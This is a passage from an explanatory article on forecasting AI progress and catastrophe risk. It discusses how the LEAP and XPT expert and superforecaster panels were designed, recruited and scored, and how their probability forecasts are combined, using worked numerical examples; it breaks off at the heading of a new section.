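The institute plans to settle the matter in December 2030 by asking the panel which scenario fits best. In the first wave, panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one. The first version of the report presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. titotal pointed out that these are different quantities. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The institute corrected the text, and argued that forecasts of a vote can at least be scored. titotal accepted that but wanted a direct question about the probability as well. That seems right, since at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question.

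Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as forecasts of cause and effect. Imagine 100 possible futures, half of them with an arms race between great powers. AI progress is rapid in 40 of the 50 futures with a race and in 10 of the 50 without one, and it is slow in the rest. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a race and 1% without, *however fast AI progresses*. The risk given rapid progress is then

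(40 × 10% + 10 × 1%) / 50 = 8.2%,

and the risk given slow progress is

(10 × 10% + 40 × 1%) / 50 = 2.8%.

The risk is almost three times as high in the rapid futures, even though speed has no effect on it. Slowing AI down without ending the arms race would not reduce the risk. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because an early disaster might lead governments to halt AI development, and that disaster would then be counted in a slow future.

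LEAP's results contain a hint of this. The median expert expected cybercrime losses in 2026 of $31 billion if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow. Advances made in 2029 can't affect losses in 2026, so the panellists may have reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress would already have better AI in 2026, or that it would differ in other ways. The two figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that its scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. Organisers could get closer to cause and effect by asking panellists to hold other conditions fixed or to forecast the effects of a particular policy.

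### When the wording fails

Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because panellists had read it in opposite ways. Asking a few people to explain a draft question in their own words is an easy way to catch such problems, but it won't catch all of them.

One dispute concerned MATH, a set of competition problems for testing AI. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the record by 2025. In early 2022, a comment below the question ruled out calculators. That July, Metaculus opened *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which had several later deadlines and apparently did not include the rule in its text. The accepted record at the end of June 2023 was 69.6%. In August, researchers reported that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% with a tool that let it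 write and run code.

That result came too late for the June deadline, but a reader who saw nothing in the question to exclude such scores asked whether they counted. One of the benchmark's creators replied that they didn't. With a calculator, a solver can try a thousand possible answers to some problems, and the human scores used for comparison came from people without calculators. Those are good reasons to ban calculators, but forecasters can't be expected to follow a rule they can't see. Someone interested in what AI can do in practice might reasonably have assumed that tools were allowed. A separate prediction about the same test, *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, avoided the problem by including the no-calculator rule in its full title.

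A clearly worded question can still miss the event people care about. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP panellists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, the US government ordered that all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, be suspended. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released.

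The ruling follows the text, and changing the criteria after the event would have been unfair to the panel. But an official who wanted to know whether governments would limit access to powerful AI would surely consider the June order relevant. Some panellists had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release, which is roughly what happened two days after the survey closed. Separate questions about restrictions before and after release would have let the panel express that view, and the order could have counted towards the second if it met the safety condition.

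## Recruiting the two panels and drawing out their probabilities

Once the questions are ready, organisers have to recruit people to answer them, and whom they choose greatly affects the estimates. In the XPT, the median expert thought human extinction by 2100 was six times as likely as the median superforecaster did. The form people use to give their answers can affect the estimates even more.

### Who counts as an expert

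No qualification exists for predicting AI, so organisers judge expertise by signs such as publications, citations and employers. For the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute had two analysts independently classify applicants by their publications and work history. If the two disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. The tournament covered several dangers, so its "experts" included specialists in subjects such as nuclear war. Only 29 AI specialists gave a probability for human extinction from AI by 2100. When someone quotes the tournament on AI, it matters whether the figure comes from those specialists or from all the experts together.

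For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues listed people to invite from four fields. They chose computer scientists from the most-cited authors and from those with top-rated papers at leading conferences, and economists partly from those who publish on AI and new technology. The industry list contained people who had worked on leading models or for AI companies that had raised a lot of money. The policy list contained research staff at institutions prominent in the debate. People on the lists could recommend others, who had to fit one of the four categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for PhD students and other junior researchers). That rule excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled.

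Citations measure a person's influence on other researchers. Someone with 100,000 citations for inventing a popular way to train neural networks may still be unable to predict how much electricity data centres will use in 2030. A person's employer is also hard to interpret. An engineer at a leading AI company may see results months before outsiders do, but she may also own shares that gain value if people expect rapid progress. Organisers can't separate her knowledge from her interests, but they can check whether people like her answer differently from other experts. In LEAP's first three surveys, the differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant.

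### Who agrees to take part

Most of the people on LEAP's lists never completed a survey.

| Field | People on the lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These counts add up to 280, fewer than the panel's 339 experts, and seem to leave out people who joined on someone's recommendation. People are also classified by the list they came from, and some computer scientists turned out to work in industry. Even so, industry staff were clearly the hardest to recruit. Employees of the leading AI laboratories, who are the people most likely to know about unreleased systems, made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered the first survey.

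People with ties to effective altruism were much more likely to respond, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Effective altruism is a social and philosophical movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they will do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has received the movement's funding, so both figures are upper estimates. Still, the share doubled, as one would expect if people worried about AI are more willing to spend time forecasting it. Murphy and colleagues point to a similar pattern in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, where AI theorists were more likely than other specialists to reply and to be worried.

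The XPT leaned further in this direction, with about 42% of its experts having attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The organisers had advertised for participants on the movement's main online forum, which probably explains part of the gap. Attending a meetup doesn't commit anyone to a view about AI, but a difference this large makes it hard to tell whether the two panels disagreed because of their knowledge or their social circles.

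Organisers can partly correct for uneven recruitment by giving some answers more weight than others. Suppose people tied to the movement give an average probability of 10% for some disaster and everyone else gives 2%. If the first group makes up 28% of the panel, the panel's average is

0.28 × 10% + 0.72 × 2% = 4.2%.

To match the invitation list, the organisers count each member of the first group as half a person and each of the others as about 1.2 people. The average then falls to

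0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2% = 3.1%.

Murphy and colleagues did this for effective altruism, age, gender, education, experience, continent and work at a leading laboratory, and their main results hardly changed. That is more reassuring about the topics of the first three surveys, which were AI progress, its use in science and its wider adoption, than about extinction, where effective altruists are more likely to differ from other specialists.

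Weights also can't correct for anything the organisers didn't record. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results argued that an academic who agrees to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, including that AI could kill everyone. Joining another tournament is normal for a superforecaster. The commenter suggested recruiting a third panel of academics from unrelated fields, whose time is about as valuable as the experts'. If this panel also gave high probabilities, willingness to join would look like a better explanation of the experts' high probabilities than expertise. That seems a good idea, and it would be fairly cheap compared with recruiting more AI specialists.

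Superforecasters are much easier to find, because Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, keeps a list of them. LEAP invited 67 people from this list and 60 took part. Since so few declined, the panel is probably close to what the organisers intended. But its members had selected themselves years earlier by volunteering to forecast world politics for fun, and nobody tested them on AI before adding them to the list.

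### Four months of argument

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's series of posts *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mistakenly swaps the sizes of the two groups, listing 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists 172 questions, many of them short-range, which would let the organisers score participants within a few years.

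Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, so the organisers had a record of what each person believed before hearing from anyone else. In later stages, superforecasters and experts worked in mixed teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts, for explanations that persuaded others, and for predicting what other participants would forecast.

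In principle, the process should have combined the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, but the participants who commented on the announcement described it as tiring. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. When he asked his teammates for feedback, it often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. He never felt any connection to his team, which was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that written comments were good enough for discussing such complicated subjects and would have liked to set up calls.

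In the tournament, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, so the final expert forecasts came from the more persistent half of an already unusual group. Hardly anyone who stayed changed their mind, but the final figures would still overstate how worried the experts were at the start if those who left were less worried about AI than those who stayed. Organisers can check this by comparing the first forecasts of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed, which is another good reason to collect forecasts before any discussion.

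### A questionnaire every month

LEAP asks much less of people at any one time. Each monthly survey has five or six questions with background data, and panellists give their probabilities and written reasons without team discussion. The institute plans to continue the surveys for at least three years. From the second year it will repeat some questions, which will show whether the panel's views are changing and which panellists are changing their minds. Even so, the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third.

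Superforecasters put more effort into the surveys than experts do, although they are paid less. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, yet the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert 44. Superforecasters also wrote more, with 47% of their explanations longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. If superforecasters prove more accurate, the extra time may be part of the reason. The organisers also offer prizes for accurate forecasts and for good explanations. A combination of people and language models judges the explanations, using criteria that the organisers keep secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

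The 1,400 members of the public come mostly from an online platform for paid research, where they had already taken part in the institute's longer projects. They receive $8 per survey. Too few Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school had joined, so the organisers sent extra invitations to these groups and then weighted the answers to match the US population. The participants are still more used to forecasting questions than the average American.

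LEAP panellists answer separately, so one confident person can't lead a whole team into a mistake. But an economist who has misunderstood how AI systems are trained may never hear from a computer scientist who could correct her. Nobody has yet shown whether people make better forecasts about AI separately or in teams.

### Asking about a very small chance

Questions about extinction raise a difficulty that questions about elections rarely do, because the right answer may be far below 1%. The Brier score gives people little reason to be careful in this range. Someone who believes the chance is 0.1% but reports 1% should expect her score to get worse by

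(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

If she believed 50% and reported 59%, she would lose 0.0081, a hundred times as much. But if the probability of a disaster were 1% rather than 0.1%, a government could be justified in spending ten times as much to prevent it.

The answer form can also distort estimates. If it accepts only whole percentages, someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to enter either 0% or 1%, which is 100 times too high. Some XPT forecasters answered exactly 0%, and it is unclear whether they thought extinction was impossible or had rounded down.

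The institute tested two question formats on members of the public. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and showed people examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times smaller. A 5% chance is slightly less likely than getting four heads in a row, while a 1 in 30 million chance is about as likely as getting 25.

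Either number is hard to take seriously as a measure of what the public believes, because most respondents probably had no number in mind until the form suggested a range. People usually see percentages in contexts such as election forecasts, where they run from perhaps 5% to 95%, and usually hear "1 in a million" in talk about lotteries.

The test changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds or the examples had the larger effect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a test that would separate them. Some people would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Others would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples matter most, the people who saw the lightning figure should give smaller answers even though they answered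 in percentages.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to the two panels. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be a serious problem. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that a shift of only a thousandfold would turn a 2% risk of extinction into 1 in 50,000. Officials would treat those as entirely different risks.

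Until somebody tests the two formats on experts and superforecasters, an organiser could randomly assign half of each panel to answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", and publish both medians. It would also help to accept probabilities of any size and show each answer back in the other format. A panellist who types 0.02% and then sees "1 in 5,000" might notice that she meant something else.

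### Paying people to predict each other

Even a perfect answer form wouldn't give people a reason to think hard about 2100, since nobody can pay them for being right. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying them for predicting each other instead. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that have no contact.
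2. They ask everyone the same question, and tell each person that her target is the median answer of the other team.
3. They calculate the two medians.
4. They pay each person according to the squared gap between her answer and the other team's median. The smaller the gap, the larger the prize.

Suppose the question is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the five members of one team answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 20%, giving a median of 3%. On the other team, Priya answers 4% and Tom answers 10%, so their squared gaps from that median are 1 and 49. Priya gets the larger prize, and it is paid this year rather than in 2100.

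This calculation doesn't use what will actually happen, but the hope is that it indirectly encourages accurate forecasts. Priya can't ask the other team what it will say, but she knows that its members are careful forecasters who are also trying to predict careful forecasters. They all have the same evidence, so her best strategy may be to study it and report her conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

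Rewarding forecasters for giving the same answer can also lead them to agree on a careless one. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each could write 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. If they all write 0, they all win and have no reason to do more work.

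The lazy outcomes disappear if Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know that one of the three does, and everyone who does the work reaches the same answer. Then 500 million is the only answer that can win. The last assumption is the doubtful one for AI, because the XPT's participants argued for months without agreeing. A forecaster who has done the work still has to guess which school of thought the other team belongs to.

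The conformity problem is easy to see in a simplified version of the model that Karger and colleagues use. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right, with weight *a*, and about the prize, with weight *b*. She believes the true figure is *t* and expects the others to say *m*. Her best answer is

(*a* × *t* + *b* × *m*) / (*a* + *b*).

If she expects the others to be unbiased, *t* and *m* are the same and she reports what she believes. But if she thinks the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should answer 4%. A larger prize would make her work harder but also pull her answer closer to 2%. So the scheme works worst when one person has noticed something the rest have missed, which is when her opinion would be most useful.

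Karger and colleagues' main defence against this is to use forecasters with excellent records, so that nobody has much reason to expect the others to be biased. They also recommend large teams that share information freely. If a forecaster has found an obscure article and thinks each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding it independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she may as well use it. But large teams don't help with an unpopular argument that everybody has read and most have rejected. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers should keep membership anonymous or use more than two teams.

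The method did well in a randomised experiment in June 2021. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for coming closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The scores below measure standardised error, so lower is better.

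| Group | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The group predicting other people's forecasts made central forecasts as accurate as those of the group predicting real outcomes. When the researchers scored the full range of possibilities that people had given, the group predicting other people's forecasts did slightly but significantly worse. Both groups were more accurate than the control group, so the prizes improved accuracy.

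The experiment was an easier case than AI risk. The forecasts looked only a month ahead, and anyone could look up recent oil prices. More importantly, the study's superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so people trying to match such forecasters were predicting forecasts tied to actual outcomes. That tie is missing when two teams predict each other's views about 2100. Superforecasters may be good enough to stay close to the evidence anyway, but this experiment couldn't show this.

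In a second study on Covid-19 policies, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of twelve accomplished forecasters how many Americans would die if, for instance, the government required masks *immediately* and everything else stayed the same. Governments tend to require masks when an outbreak is bad, so an ordinary conditional forecast would have mixed up the effect of the rule with the severity of the outbreak that prompted it. The same wording would suit questions about AI regulation.

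The XPT avoided most of the conformity problem by asking people for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of other people's, so a dissenter could state her real view and still compete for the prize. People who predicted the others well also tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. They may have had better judgement, or their own views may have been close to the middle of the panel. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a view near the middle will predict the panel well without any special insight.

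### When a forecast of votes became a probability

A prediction of what people will say is easily mistaken for a prediction of what will happen. Experts expected "rapid" to get 23% of the panel's votes, and LEAP's first report mistakenly presented that figure as the probability of rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues made the same mistake with the 28% that experts expected for "slow".

Yarrow Bouchard spotted the error before titotal analysed it in detail. titotal found that a footnote in the report described the question in yet another way, as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". If the researchers could mix up these versions, the superforecaster who admitted answering the wrong question was probably not the only panellist who did, especially as the form didn't repeat the question after the long scenario descriptions.

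Nobody can work out the missing probabilities from the answers. A panellist might say 23% because she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and trusts the whole panel to recognise it. She might also say 23% if she is certain that progress will be slow but expects 23% of her colleagues to mistake it for rapid progress because the latest product launch impressed them too much.

Even a panellist with clear beliefs would need to know how the organisers will score her to work out her best answer, and very few people will do that calculation in the middle of a questionnaire. LEAP's penalty for this question is based on the squared error, which makes her best answer the average of the results she expects, weighted by their probability, so someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance might answer 26%. If the penalty were the size of the error, her best answer would be 10%, the share of votes she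 expects if progress isn't rapid, because she thinks that result is the most likely.

Karger defended the design by arguing that it separates a person's own opinions from her view of the experts as a group. A stubborn panellist, for example, might call progress rapid whatever happens. The organisers would learn nothing from his own vote in 2030, but they could still learn something from his forecast of everyone else's votes. The vote also has an advantage over ordinary reciprocal scoring, because the panel will cast it after watching five years of actual progress.

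The institute has corrected the report, but at least one copy with the original sentence is still online, so the "23% chance" will probably keep turning up. Karger said the error didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the other results.

Panellists would answer three questions, starting with the direct one that titotal wanted. They would then give the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and finally the share of the panel that will agree with them if they turn out to be right about rapid progress. The organisers could never score the first answer, but it is the one most readers want, and asking for it separately would make it harder to confuse with the others.

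## Combining many answers into one probability

A panel of 60 people produces 60 probabilities, but most officials want a single figure. Analysts can combine the answers using several rules, which can give very different results when the risk is small.

### Why a crowd can beat its members

By the identity behind Hypermind's case for crowds, the squared error of a plain average is its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Say Maya, Leo and Ines give an event 10%, 20% and 60%, and it doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.137. The variance of their forecasts is 0.047, and the crowd forecast of 30% has a squared error of

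0.137 − 0.047 = 0.09.

The identity holds because each person's error is the difference between their answer and the average plus the difference between the average and the truth. Squaring and averaging the errors makes the cross terms cancel, because differences from an average always add up to zero.

Maya and Leo both beat the crowd on this question, but the crowd can beat all three forecasters over several questions if a different person is badly wrong each time. For example, Maya might give 60% to a second event and Leo 60% to a third, with each forecaster giving 10%, 20% and 60% once across the three questions. If none of the events happens, each person's average error is 0.137, while the crowd's error is 0.09 every time. Something like this probably explains why only six people beat the plain average in the Johns Hopkins disease project.

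Averaging doesn't help with a mistake that everyone shares. If all three had read the same alarming article and added 20 points to their forecasts, they would disagree exactly as much as before, but the crowd would say 50% and its error would be 0.25. Page gives a formula for the error to expect from a crowd of *n* people:

*B*² + *V*/*n* + *C*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *B* is their average bias, *V* is the average variance of their individual errors, and *C* is the average covariance, which is high when people tend to make the same mistakes. Adding people reduces only the part of the error that comes from *V*. With a bias of 10 points, a *V* of 0.04 and a *C* of 0.02, one person has an expected error of 0.05, ten people 0.032 and a hundred people 0.0302. The error stays above 0.03 however large the crowd is. If AI specialists share mistakes in this way, recruiting another 90 of them would reduce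 the error much less than finding a few people who know different things.

*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that the more diverse of two groups has the better average only if their members are equally accurate on average, and that greater diversity often makes the members less accurate. If a fourth person joined Maya, Leo and Ines and said 90%, the variance would more than double, but so would the crowd's error. Servan-Schreiber therefore went too far when he told ActuIA that the more experts diverge, the more likely their combined opinion is to be the most reliable.

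### Five experts and five rules

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 40%. Some rules for combining their answers use odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. In the table, *p* is a probability, *o* is the odds and *w* is the weight given to a person.

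| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* | 10.8% |
| Median | The middle answer | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *o* = the *n*th root of *o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ, then *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*) | 2.9% |
| Weighted mean | (*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) | 8.6% if the 3% expert counts three times, 19.2% if the 40% expert does |
| Extremised geometric mean | Raise the combined *o* to a power *a* above 1, then convert it to *p* | 0.5% if *a* is 1.5 |

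If the experts had answered 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, the mean, the median and the geometric mean would all be about 50%. The three methods give different results when the answers are small and differ by large factors, as they do for extinction.

The mean is 10.8%, and 8 of those 10.8 points come from the expert who said 40%. It is still the correct probability if each of the five experts is equally likely to be the one who is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean of those two answers is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

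The main argument for the mean is that it keeps the probabilities of all the scenarios adding up to 100%. Suppose three panellists divide 100% between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, each giving 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%. The medians are 10% each and add up to only 30%, and the geometric means of the odds give probabilities that add up to about 80%. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues report means for LEAP's scenario questions, although they use medians almost everywhere else.

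One person who misplaces a decimal point can hardly move the median, which is useful, but the median also doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. If the experts who said 10% and 40% both changed their answers to 90%, the median would still be 3%. An official deciding whether to prepare for a disaster would surely want to know that two in five experts saw a 90% chance of it.

The geometric mean of odds reflects differences between very small probabilities, which barely change the plain mean. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the plain mean is biased near the ends of the scale. If the best possible estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but as much as 90 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Odds have no upper limit. If the lowest of the five experts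 had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would stay at 10.8%, while the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 2.9% to 1.2%.

That makes it a good rule when extreme answers reflect knowledge rather than carelessness. A single answer of 0% also makes the whole panel's figure 0%, and some XPT forecasters did answer 0%. Analysts can replace zeros with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. Replacing a zero from the lowest expert with 0.01% would give a panel figure of 1.8%, while 0.001% would give 1.2%.

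### Who should count for more

Weighting by track record makes sense when forecasters have one. Prescience does this, and Atanasov and colleagues go further and recommend using small crowds of proven forecasters, which gives everyone else a weight of zero. Most AI experts have no forecasting record. LEAP will produce one as its questions resolve, but at first that record will cover only short-range questions.

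Baron and colleagues asked forecasters in the IARPA tournament to rate their own expertise on each question. The combined forecasts improved when the researchers weighted them by these ratings and left out the people who gave themselves the lowest. Organisers of an AI exercise could easily collect such ratings, although people who work on AI may rate their own expertise more generously than the tournament's volunteers did on subjects such as Italian politics.

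The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of average. Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compared rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The plain mean had a Brier score of 0.138. Switching to the geometric mean of odds improved it to 0.130, but keeping the mean and giving more weight to recent forecasts improved it to 0.122. This gain isn't available in a survey that everyone answers once in the same month, because it has no old forecasts to discount.

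### Pushing the figure away from 50%

Extremising, which moves the combined probability further from 50%, is the most controversial of the rules. Baron and colleagues argue for it with the example of several people who have different pieces of evidence and all say 60%. Each holds back because she knows she is missing something. Someone with all their evidence would have good reason to be more confident than any of them, so an analyst should raise the combined figure above 60%.

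This adjustment worked well on the tournament's first-year questions. For the half of forecasters who rated themselves more expert, the best power for the mean was 2.43, which cut their Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. The less expert half needed a power of 3.08, presumably because each of them had less of the evidence, and their score fell from 0.196 to 0.139, slightly better than the more expert half's. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) also beat several common rules with a similar one-parameter formula in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

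Baron and colleagues chose their powers after they knew the outcomes, which makes any rule look better than it would have at the time. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) offer a way to choose the power in advance. They assume that each extra expert adds less new information than the last, and find the factor that does best in the worst case, which is about 1.73 for a large panel. Their proof is about estimates of quantities, and applying it to probabilities is Sevilla's own extension. Neyman told him that the factor should ultimately come from data.

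For AI risk, a more basic difficulty is choosing which probability to push the forecast away from. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that it should be the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before looking at any evidence. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about one day in ten, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. Sevilla's results support this. When he pushed away from 36%, the share of Metaculus questions that had resolved "yes", the score improved from 0.111 to 0.106. A forecaster wouldn't have known that share in advance, though.

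Adjusting the five experts' combined figure of 2.9% gives very different results depending on the starting probability. Pushing it away from 50% with a factor of 1.5 gives 0.5%. But perhaps a sensible person would start at 0.1%, and the evidence about AI has moved the experts up to 2.9%. Pushing the figure away from 0.1% with the same factor gives 13.9%. Nobody has a base rate for AI catastrophes, so nobody knows which direction is right.

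Lichtendahl and colleagues also find that there is less reason to extremise when experts share much of their information, and that an analyst should sometimes move the average back towards the base rate instead. Extremising suits a platform such as Prescience, where analysts can learn from many resolved questions, but it is a poor choice for a one-off question about 2100.

### When the rule matters as much as the panel

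Now suppose five superforecasters answer the same question with 0.05%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 25%. Their median is 1%, a third of the experts' 3%, but their mean is 5.9%. A newspaper that compared the experts' median with the superforecasters' mean would report that the superforecasters were twice as worried. Even without that mistake, switching from the median to the mean raises the experts' figure by more than replacing the superforecasters with experts does.

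Organisers should therefore choose the rule before the answers come in, because someone who has already seen both 3% and 10.8% can easily find reasons for the result she prefers.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A combined forecast can span a wide range because each forecaster is uncertain or because the forecasters disagree. Suppose two people forecast what percentage of US work hours AI will assist in 2030. Both might think 10% and 30% are equally likely, or one might be sure of 10% and the other sure of 30%. Averaging their forecasts gives an even chance of 10% or 30% in both cases. An official would want to respond differently to the second case, because at least one forecaster is badly wrong and it would be worth finding out why.

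For forecasts of quantities, analysts can separate the two with a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts.

Murphy and colleagues applied this to LEAP's experts. Across the questions that let people give a range, 49% of the variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Roughly half the variation might therefore remain even if the experts resolved all their disagreements.

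The balance between individuals' uncertainty and disagreement among them changes with the time horizon. For work hours, the standard deviation of the experts' combined distribution rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the share due to individuals' uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. The experts were less sure of their own forecasts for the later date, but their disagreement grew even faster. These shares are approximate because they depend on the curves that the researchers fitted to each person's three numbers.

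A forecast on a yes-or-no question doesn't come with a range showing how uncertain the forecaster is. An expert who gives a 3% chance of catastrophe may have studied the question for years or thought about it for a minute, and her written reasons may be the only clue as to which.

### What to publish beside the figure

The median expert in LEAP expected AI to assist 18% of work hours in 2030. Murphy and colleagues give three ranges with this figure:

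| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 9% to 30% | The middle half of the experts' median forecasts, a measure of disagreement |
| 9% to 28% | The median of the experts' 25th percentiles and the median of their 75th percentiles, a measure of individual uncertainty |
| 7.3% to 34.6% | The middle half of the combined distribution, which includes both |

The first two look almost identical by coincidence. The third is the best summary of everything the experts believe, but it isn't necessarily the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues warn that combining well-calibrated distributions in this way produces a badly calibrated one.

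A fair summary of the five experts' answers would give a median of 3%, quartiles of 1% and 10%, a full range of 0.1% to 40%, and a mean of 10.8%. It should also include the fact that only five people answered, and how many the organisers invited. With so few answers, one absence makes a large difference. If the expert who said 3% had not answered, the median would have been 5.5%.

Organisers should also state the rule they used, any weights, and how they handled zeros. Ideally, they would publish every answer without names so that readers can apply a different rule.

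### One crowd or two

There is a reasonable case for combining experts and superforecasters into one crowd. They probably make different mistakes, and averaging helps most when they do. The Johns Hopkins project got good results by combining health professionals with Hypermind's champions. Existing research gives little reason to exclude either group. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies that compared them, and in the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, the Institute for Progress judged the top forecasters only slightly better than domain experts.

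A pooled probability depends on how many people of each kind happened to take part. Say the average expert puts the probability of a disaster at 6% and the average superforecaster puts it at 1%. Those same averages give a pooled mean of 5.2% with LEAP's 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, but 3.4% with the XPT's 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

A commenter on Sevilla's post suggested a more ambitious method, which takes a base rate from well-calibrated generalists who have done little research and pushes the experts' figure further away from it. If the generalists said 1% and the experts 3%, multiplying the gap in log odds by 1.5 would give 5.1%, which is higher than either group's answer. This could make sense if the experts had evidence that the generalists lacked. It would be hard to justify after an exercise like the XPT, in which the superforecasters had already read the experts'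 arguments.

Reporting each group's probability separately, as LEAP does, seems better for most purposes. Officials can then see that the two groups disagree, and organisers can score each group later. An organiser who must supply a single number can weight the two groups equally, whatever their sizes, and print each group's figure next to the combined one. In the example above, the combined figure would be 3.5%, printed with the 6% and the 1%.

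## What the two groups forecast about risks

How much experts and superforecasters disagree about AI depends on the size of the disaster and how far ahead they are forecasting. In 2022, AI specialists thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times as likely as superforecasters did. In 2026, the two groups gave the same chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. Superforecasters thought a smaller-scale AI accident or attack was slightly more likely than experts did.

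### The forecasts of 2022

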